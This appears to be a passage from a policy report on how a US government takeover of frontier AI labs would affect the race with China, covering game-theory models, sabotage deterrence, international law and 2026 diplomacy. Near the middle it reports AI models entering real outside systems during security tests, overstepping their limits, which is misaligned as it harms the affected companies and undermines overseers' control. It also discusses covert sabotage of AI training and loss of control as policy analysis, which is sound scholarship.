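Suppose a takeover gives one state a lead big enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. The leader does best by pausing whatever its rival does, since it is likely to win anyway. The laggard does best by racing, and would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With the leader pausing and the laggard racing, the leader still wins 62% of the time, but the laggard wins the other 38% recklessly, which creates about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

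With the longer lead, the risk is lower than the 15% when both states race but higher than the zero risk when both pause. The longer lead is therefore an improvement for states already locked in a race, but a loss for states that could have agreed to stop. This is again a result about centralization, and it applies only to the extent that centralization widens the gap. The calculation also holds the laggard's capability fixed, although the Chinese government could respond by merging its own labs.

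### What changes when a government decides

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that countries guide the pace of development and that firms follow. This is not yet true of the United States, where the government has no general say over what labs train. A takeover would make the assumption far more realistic because the government would own or command the labs, even if it did not merge them.

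In their model, the country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each can develop at a normal pace or accelerate. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both. The extra benefit from accelerating alone is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

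If this exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In a coordination game, the outcome depends on what each side believes the other will do. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 2. The benefit from accelerating alone is then 1.2, and restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will accelerate is below 40%. If the Chinese government put that chance at 30%, it would hold back, but it would accelerate if an American takeover persuaded it that the chance was 50%, even if nothing else had changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the same logic when they warn that an American race could set off a Chinese one.

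Nationalization would let the US government slow AI development across the whole country, which no single company can do, or speed it up. Its choice would depend partly on its goals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. If governments think this way, replacing a company with a government could intensify the race.

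That formula is an assumption about states, but companies also lose when competitors improve. A company that falls six months behind may lose its customers and investors. A government can keep funding a lab that earns nothing, so state ownership could remove this commercial pressure while adding the fear of falling behind militarily. It is hard to say in general which would matter more, but that fear would presumably affect a project under a defence ministry more than one under a science agency.

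A cautious public owner might also influence its competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to slower, safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that a government project designed for safety could have a similar effect on private labs. But a complete takeover would leave no private American labs to influence, only foreign governments, which would have little reason to trust the commitment.

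The timing of a takeover also matters. In a version of the RAND game with many rounds, AGI could arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats then has more to lose. A takeover prompted by the belief that AGI was months away would come when restraint was hardest to sustain. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, finds that shared risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

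### Secrecy and slow detection

Later work gives good reasons to doubt that a secret state project would make the race safer, despite the earlier finding that ignorance does. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model, so that the state with the higher score usually wins but not always. In their version, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. It is also safer when states don't know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own, but a government that owned its labs would almost certainly know what they could do.

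The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private knowledge. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about production. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had only 4, while it had 40. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. But openness does not always slow a race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that the United States was close behind, and they sped up their own programme.

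Secrecy does more damage when rivals can watch and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where the top development speed is 1. If either company's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can both race, or both keep pace with safety.

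Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The economists summarize the danger of racing in a number called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), restraint cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

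Suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay *L*, because both keep their newest models internal. A company that secretly starts racing gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other can react. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of twelve months, the lead is six months of development at top speed. In the middle range, and as long as the hazard stays bounded, restraint lasts only if the delay is below some maximum. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, quick detection also limits how far both sides race, because a company gains little by holding out for a short time after its rival stops.

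Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for profit-seeking companies, but they think it might apply to competition between the United States and China. It fits a race lasting several years better than the 2013 model, because the teams in that model choose only once and cannot punish anyone who cheats. Merging the labs or buying their shares would not change the delay as long as the project kept releasing its best models. A classified project could lengthen the delay from months to years, and so could a private lab that did its most advanced work under a secret contract.

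## Sabotage, pre-emptive attack and accidents under state control

A government that is falling behind in AI can steal the leader's models, sabotage its training runs or, if frightened enough, bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state-run project to build superintelligence would invite all three. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

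Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing against an AI Manhattan Project, which the 2024 commission had proposed to Congress a few months earlier. The original project kept its main secrets from Germany and Japan by working in remote places. A superintelligence project would need vast data centres that satellites can spot, and a large staff from which a foreign intelligence service might recruit. They expect that rivals would notice the project early, treat it as a bid for dominance and have the means to cripple it.

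### How MAIM would work

They expect a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which fear of sabotage deters any bid for dominance. Rivals would have reason to sabotage an AI project both because its success could leave them at its owner's mercy and because its owner could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

The mildest step is espionage, which also helps a rival choose targets. The next is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker corrupts training data or quietly degrades a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. A state that needed quicker results could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Physical strikes on data centres are a further step, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need them.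 The most severe steps are threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider war.

All of this depends on timing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, which is how long it needs to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a forbidden one:

detection time + response time < breakout time

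Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a project and one month to disrupt it, while breakout takes six. The threat of sabotage then works. Nationalization could undermine that threat, because secrecy would lengthen detection and pooled chips might shorten breakout. If detection and breakout each took four months, the rival would be too late to disrupt the project, so it would have a reason to strike early on poor evidence.

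### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. AI improves in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war the way a nuclear launch does. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name a red line, the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. They also argue that vague lines can deter. The US military has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

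The recursion is a better red line than "AGI", but a foreign spy would still have to tell mostly automated research from fully automated research. There may also be little time. David Abecassis objects that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it takes months to years in most projections, and that states could fall back on earlier red lines if it were faster.

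Detection is difficult even without a recursion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about this weakness, and Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might split training across many sites or move it underground. Even a visible data centre reveals little about the abilities of the model inside. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help their case much, because MAIM itself needs good visibility to work.

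Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state ends up without its project whether it gives it up or loses it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. On this account, MAIM delays a bid for dominance more than it prevents one. Hendrycks and Khoja seem content with that, as they want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable.

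Retaliation may be the most serious obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. If both are right, the upper steps of the ladder are hard to threaten credibly, and MAIM would consist mostly of spying and covert tampering. Tampering is also a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary software fault.

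In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects to comparing MAIM with the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr and the other RAND critics fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive, but say that the nuclear comparison is a teaching aid and that states would be tempted to pre-empt anyway.

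### Whether the case for racing also justifies an attack

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about state projects without relying on a deterrence scheme. They start from two assumptions behind the call to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. A rival that believed the same things would have good reason to stop the project, by force if necessary, and would have to attack before the system was finished. It might hope that a limited attack would lead to only a limited war, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

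Better security could protect the project's lead by preventing theft, but rivals who could not keep up by stealing its work would find force more attractive. A close race would give rivals some hope of winning and so less reason to attack, but it would take away the time for safety work that the lead was meant to provide.

This is a strong reply to anyone who is confident in both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who merely thinks a decisive advantage is possible, because racing is far less harmful than war. Suppose that Chinese leaders value escaping domination at 100, that they expect losses of 5 from racing and 40 from retaliation if they attack, and that either option has an even chance of working. Racing is then worthwhile if they put the chance of a decisive advantage above 10%, but attacking is worthwhile only above 80%. Between those figures, they have reason to race but not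 to attack. A takeover could still matter if it raised their estimate.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend the assumption of a decisive advantage. They say such an advantage would require a very rapid leap in military capability and a way to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

The leader in AI may not pull far ahead of its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs, and that in 2025 no lab could reliably stop a capable state from stealing its weights. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and a usable weapon. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that once AI does the research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is over whether this would happen, which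 cannot be inferred from earlier, slower progress.

The nuclear condition looks harder to meet. As discussed in an interview by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American leverage over Russia is limited because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear escalation on issues it cares about enough. To remove that limit, an attacker would have to find or disable nearly all of the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and be confident of succeeding on the first attempt.

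AI could be dangerous well short of that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that it could help locate submarines and missiles, and that even the belief that it could do so might lead nuclear powers to keep their weapons closer to launch.

Expert opinion on the risk of preventive war varies widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and work led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider whether a state might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for itself, a danger that MAIM leaves aside. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking currently describe a gradual competition, with no moment of great strategic disadvantage ahead.

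### What a takeover would change for an attacker

The RAND critics' practical objection to MAIM was that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A takeover that merged the labs at a few sites would weaken that objection. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the centralization needed for extreme security would leave a project more exposed to a single attack.

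State protection would make each site harder to penetrate, but a takeover might increase a rival's motive to attack by even more. In an invented example, a rival attacks if its chance of success multiplied by the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the losses it expects from attacking, which are 4.5. Before the takeover, the chance is 80% and the harm is 5, which gives 4, so it holds back. Afterwards, better security cuts the chance to 50%, but alarm doubles the harm to 10, which gives 5, so it attacks. If the government instead spread the project over five sites and the rival had to disable all of them, each with an independent 50% chance, it would succeed about 3% of the time. That figure understates the risk, since one software flaw might affect all five sites and a rival may be satisfied with a delay.

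A state that owns its AI developers can still disperse their facilities. Mazarr recommends hiding, scattering and hardening AI facilities, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead keep large data centres vulnerable, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting a rival's models. Resilience seems the safer policy, because it does not require anyone to judge the right moment for an attack. But a government that suddenly began building bunkers just after a takeover would look very much as if it were preparing to bid for dominance.

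It is less clear that an attack on a state lab would be a graver act than an attack on a company. In peacetime, the UN Charter's ban on force protects a country's territory regardless of who owns the buildings on it, so a missile strike on a private data centre in Virginia would already be an attack on the United States. For less severe attacks, such as hacks, ownership has not clearly determined how governments respond. The United States answered North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, a private studio, with sanctions. The 2012 cyberattack on Saudi Aramco, a state company, did not lead to a military strike either, though it wiped tens of thousands of computers.

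In 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by computer for the benefit of their companies, but they made no such promise about spying for national security. A Chinese theft from a US government lab would fall more plainly outside that agreement than a theft from a private company.

In March 2026 Iranian attacks forced three Amazon data centres offline, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Under this test, Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon would not make every Amazon building a lawful target, and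 an attacker could not justify striking a site merely because it had once trained a military model.

A merged project under military command would easily meet this test in wartime, while a state-owned lab that served only civilians should not. Many labs would serve both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel hold that a building with some military use is a target as a whole, and that an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. A government that ran hospital records and military planning on the same servers would therefore put the records at risk. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that strikes on data centres can spread a conflict to new areas.

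### When a lab's acts count as the state's

A nationalized lab could also cause a crisis by accident, and the government might then be legally responsible for it. The standard rules for attributing conduct to a state are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts accept many of them as customary law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaks an obligation it owes to other states.

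Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armed forces and government agencies. Article 5 covers other bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that guards prisoners, but only while they are using that authority. Article 8 covers conduct that people or groups carry out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

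None of these articles mentions ownership. In its commentary on Article 8, the Commission explains that a company remains legally separate even if the state founded and owns it. Its acts count as the state's only if it exercises governmental authority, or if the state uses its ownership or control to bring about a particular result. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company seized property. This did not count as the state's act, because nobody proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

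General control over a group does not make a state responsible for everything the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. By the same reasoning, a government with the final say over a lab's training and releases would be responsible for a release it ordered, but perhaps not for an accident in a test that officials knew nothing about.

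### The 2026 break-ins

Several accidents of this kind happened in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

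The developers were private, so the intrusions would count as acts of the United States only if officials had directed them. Under other arrangements the answer could change:

| Legal position of the lab | Would the intrusion count as the state's act? |
|---|---|
| **Company with the state as a minority shareholder** | No, unless officials directed it |
| **Company wholly owned by the state** | Usually no, for the same reason |
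| **Company with legal power to run state cyber operations** | Only if the test was part of that official work |
| **Government agency** | Yes, even if the model went beyond its instructions |

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including agencies, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If Anthropic had been an agency, the US government could not have excused itself by saying that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real. A model has no legal personality, so lawyers would examine the conduct of the agency that ran it, including the faulty connection.

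The US government might still not have broken international law. The rule against intervening in another country's affairs prohibits only coercive acts, and an accidental entry is not coercive. Governments disagree about whether entry alone violates sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.

If Meta were a state organ, the legal consequences of an intrusion would depend largely on where the affected company and its systems were. An intrusion confined to an American company would normally be a matter for American law, but a foreign company's government could take up its case. Google's position could be more awkward, because if the three companies were each in a different country, each government could make its own claim.

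A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and repair the damage. Until it does, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps, short of force, that would otherwise be illegal. They might include disrupting the agency's computers. An accident at a government lab could give a rival a legal argument for mild sabotage that it would not have against a private lab. The argument would largely disappear if the government quickly admitted the mistake, ended the test and paid compensation. That would be hard for a secret military project, and a rival that discovered the intrusion itself would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

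## Whether state control makes international agreements easier to reach

A government that wants other countries to limit their frontier AI has to offer limits of its own. The US government would now have to get a handful of private companies, each with its own investors and lobbyists, to accept those limits. If it controlled the labs, it could promise the limits directly, as it can promise not to launch its own missiles. But it might then value the labs too much to limit them.

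### What a government can promise about its own project

Presidents can act quickly on weapons the government already owns. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking Congress, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. A formal treaty on AI would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate regardless of who owned the labs, but a president who controlled them could start complying immediately. A president would probably need a new law to cap training at private labs, since the June order creates no mandatory licence.

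Promises made this way are also easy to reverse. If the limits were written into law, the next president would have to win a vote in Congress before dropping them.

Oil is a closer comparison than missiles, because it is a commercial product that both states and private companies sell. In April 2020, after pandemic lockdowns had cut demand, Saudi Arabia, Russia and their partners agreed to reduce output by 9.7 million barrels a day. The Saudi government could instruct its state company to comply. American officials had pushed for the deal but could not order private companies to join it, so they offered little more than a forecast that low prices would lead drillers to pump less. Still, Russia got cuts from private companies as well as state ones. And Mexico, which was trying to revive its state oil company, Pemex, nearly blocked the deal by agreeing to cut only 100,000 of the 400,000 barrels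 a day its partners had requested.

State control would also end lobbying by the labs, which could be a serious obstacle to an agreement. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, partly because inspectors might have exposed companies' trade secrets. AI companies and their investors are already active in politics. In 2025 backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation.

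Government negotiators might also know more about the technology under state control. During the June dispute over Fable 5, according to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division apparently warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Officials had to weigh one company's account against the other's. A government that owned the developer could run its own tests, although the results might not reach its diplomats. At the US-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969, for example, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's own civilians.

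### The trust dilemma

Whether a promise of restraint would hold depends on what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. If it gains a great deal, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, which is the same kind of game as the coordination game in RAND's model. The trust-dilemma payoffs below are theirs, and the others are invented for comparison:

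| What happens | State A's payoff in a trust dilemma | State A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Both states hold back** | 10 | 10 |
| **A races alone** | 2 | 12 |
| **Both states race** | 1 | 1 |
| **A holds back alone** | 0 | 0 |

(The table in *The Manhattan Trap* fits its own text only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In the trust dilemma, A does better by matching its rival, so it has a reason to race only if it believes the rival will.

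Katzke and Futerman assign such a low payoff to a state that races alone because they think it might provoke a war or lose control of its own AI system. They also think that even if it avoided both, the few people in charge of the system would gain enough power at home to threaten democracy.

The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above about 11%. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 50% confident that the rival would hold back, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that felt sure it could control superintelligence and deter an attack might well put the payoff that high. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty is possible is about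 the size of this payoff, which nobody can measure.

A government that accepts the dangers of superintelligence might still build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if considerable doubt remained. Katzke and Futerman expect confidence in such an agreement to come mostly from checking the other side's compliance rather than from promises alone.

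The argument for a takeover is that it might raise *p* by reducing the number of parties. Suppose racing alone is worth 9, so each party holds back only if it is more than 50% confident that all the others will. If five labs decide independently and each has an 80% chance of holding back, each lab sees only a 41% chance that the other four will all hold back, so it races. If a takeover leaves one project in each country, each project sees an 80% chance that the other will hold back, so it holds back too. This example assumes that a single racing lab spoils the deal for everyone. A takeover is also not strictly necessary, because a government that could bind all its labs by law would turn them into one party too.

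### Treaties that already bind private companies

Governments have regulated private companies under an international agreement without having to nationalize them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, requires each government to forbid anyone on its territory from making or using chemical weapons, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set quantities have to declare them, and international inspectors visit private plants.

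The American chemical industry lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its trade association helped negotiators work out inspections that companies could accept, then pressed the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because it restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Frontier labs might be harder to win over, because a cap on training would limit their main product, while chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons.

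The Convention also shows how slow the legal route can be. The Senate approved it in April 1997, Congress passed the law applying it to companies in October 1998, and American companies did not have to file their declarations until 2000. A three-year delay would matter much more in AI, where a frontier model can become obsolete in less than a year. Congress could shorten the delay by passing that kind of law before negotiations ended, which would still be a smaller step than taking over the labs.

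Nuclear inspection gives even less support to the idea that state ownership helps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects privately owned reactors in Japan and elsewhere. The main programmes it does not inspect are the military programmes of the recognized nuclear powers, which belong to governments.

### How ownership could make a government less willing

A government that had paid for a lab would have its own reasons to oppose limits on it. Under Senator Sanders's proposal, for example, every American might receive a yearly dividend from AI companies, and voters who came to expect it might punish a president who capped the companies' growth. The military stake could be even larger. In the trust dilemma, a government that came to value racing alone at 9 rather than 2 would need about four and a half times as much confidence in its rival before it held back.

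Nationalization would not end lobbying, because government laboratories lobby too. In June 1957, when President Eisenhower was considering a halt to nuclear tests, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller visited him from the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore. They told him that further testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout, and he became less willing to stop testing. A president may find government scientists who call for more experiments harder to discount than a company with an obvious financial motive for opposing a treaty.

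If the takeover put a military department in charge, its commanders would gain something close to a veto over international agreements. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground only on certain conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. President Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow weapons development. An AI agreement reached on similar terms might ban public releases of dangerous models without restricting classified training.

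Military control could also make inspections riskier for a government. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because states fear exposing secrets to inspectors. The problem is worse when the technology is deeply embedded in the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about agreements on superintelligence because it would not yet be part of any military system while states were negotiating. That argument would be much weaker if a project shared computers and staff with war planners from the start.

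### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to hand a state monopoly to an international body. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government owned all of them. That March, a report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material.

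President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch presented it on 14 June with tougher terms. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

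Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approach required Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

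The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's asked the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were building bombs. Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Complete state control did not solve this problem, which had nothing to do with private ownership.

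State control may even have made the American offer less generous. In July Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had also warned Baruch against a hasty agreement. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. It also seemed to have time, since General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought its monopoly might last as long as 20 years.

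The failure of the 1946 talks is an imperfect test of what would happen with AI. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may not have accepted any plan that stopped it. There was also no private bomb-maker in 1946, so the talks can't show whether private control would have made agreement easier or harder. Their failure shows that state control is not enough to produce an agreement, but it could still help. The United States might also find it easier to compromise over AI than Truman did over the bomb, because a lead of a few months over China is worth less than a monopoly.

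### What the talks of 2026 achieved

The American and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 discussing AI while their leading labs remained largely in private hands. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on frontier models was up for discussion when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Before the two leaders' next meeting, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they had signed nothing on AI in Beijing.

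At that meeting, in Washington in September, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though it cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

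By mid-November, neither the US nor China had said publicly what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. It is unclear whether such an event would require a call to Beijing. State control could help, because a government can report an accident at a private lab only if the company tells it. But a government may be more reluctant to report an accident at its own secret project.

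Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that it included sharing methods for testing models. Bessent also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, which China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention.

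Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differed. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military uses. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The agreement was also not entirely new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November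 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The most specific results of these talks concern the two governments' armed forces and their communications with each other, which they already control. Neither government promised anything about what its labs would train. Supporters of nationalization could reasonably cite this as evidence, because Bessent could hardly promise mandatory checks while the American scheme was formally voluntary. But the promises the governments made were also the ones that required the least of them, which may explain the pattern just as well.

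China's example suggests that private ownership is a minor obstacle to agreement. Beijing already requires security assessments for many public AI services and can put heavy pressure on its companies, yet its account of Shenzhen was the vaguest of the three. Trump did not seem to want much more. On the day of the meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead. Control of those labs would have given Trump more to offer Xi, but there is little sign that he would have offered it.

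Self-interest could still bring the two governments closer. Thorbecke points out that China's AI safety framework, which the government updated in September, now explicitly covers loss of control, and that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate AI it cannot control. She expects more progress from self-interest than from a top-down accord, and thinks companies and researchers could share safety information without a treaty. If she is right, a takeover that placed those researchers under security restrictions would close a useful route to cooperation.

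OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body like the IAEA, potentially with China as a member, according to The Cairo Review. OpenAI may have commercial reasons for preferring one global system to many national ones, and supporting a body in principle is much easier than accepting its limits. Even so, the proposal makes it harder to assume that companies will always oppose an agreement. The Cairo Review presents such a body as a way for the United States and China to discuss release thresholds and crises before their security officials decide that state control is the only safe option. On that view, an agreement need not wait for state control and could make it less likely.

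Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Nationalizing the American labs would do little to simplify negotiations on that scale, because it would remove only a few companies from a discussion among 193 member states, most of which have no frontier lab they could offer to restrain in return.

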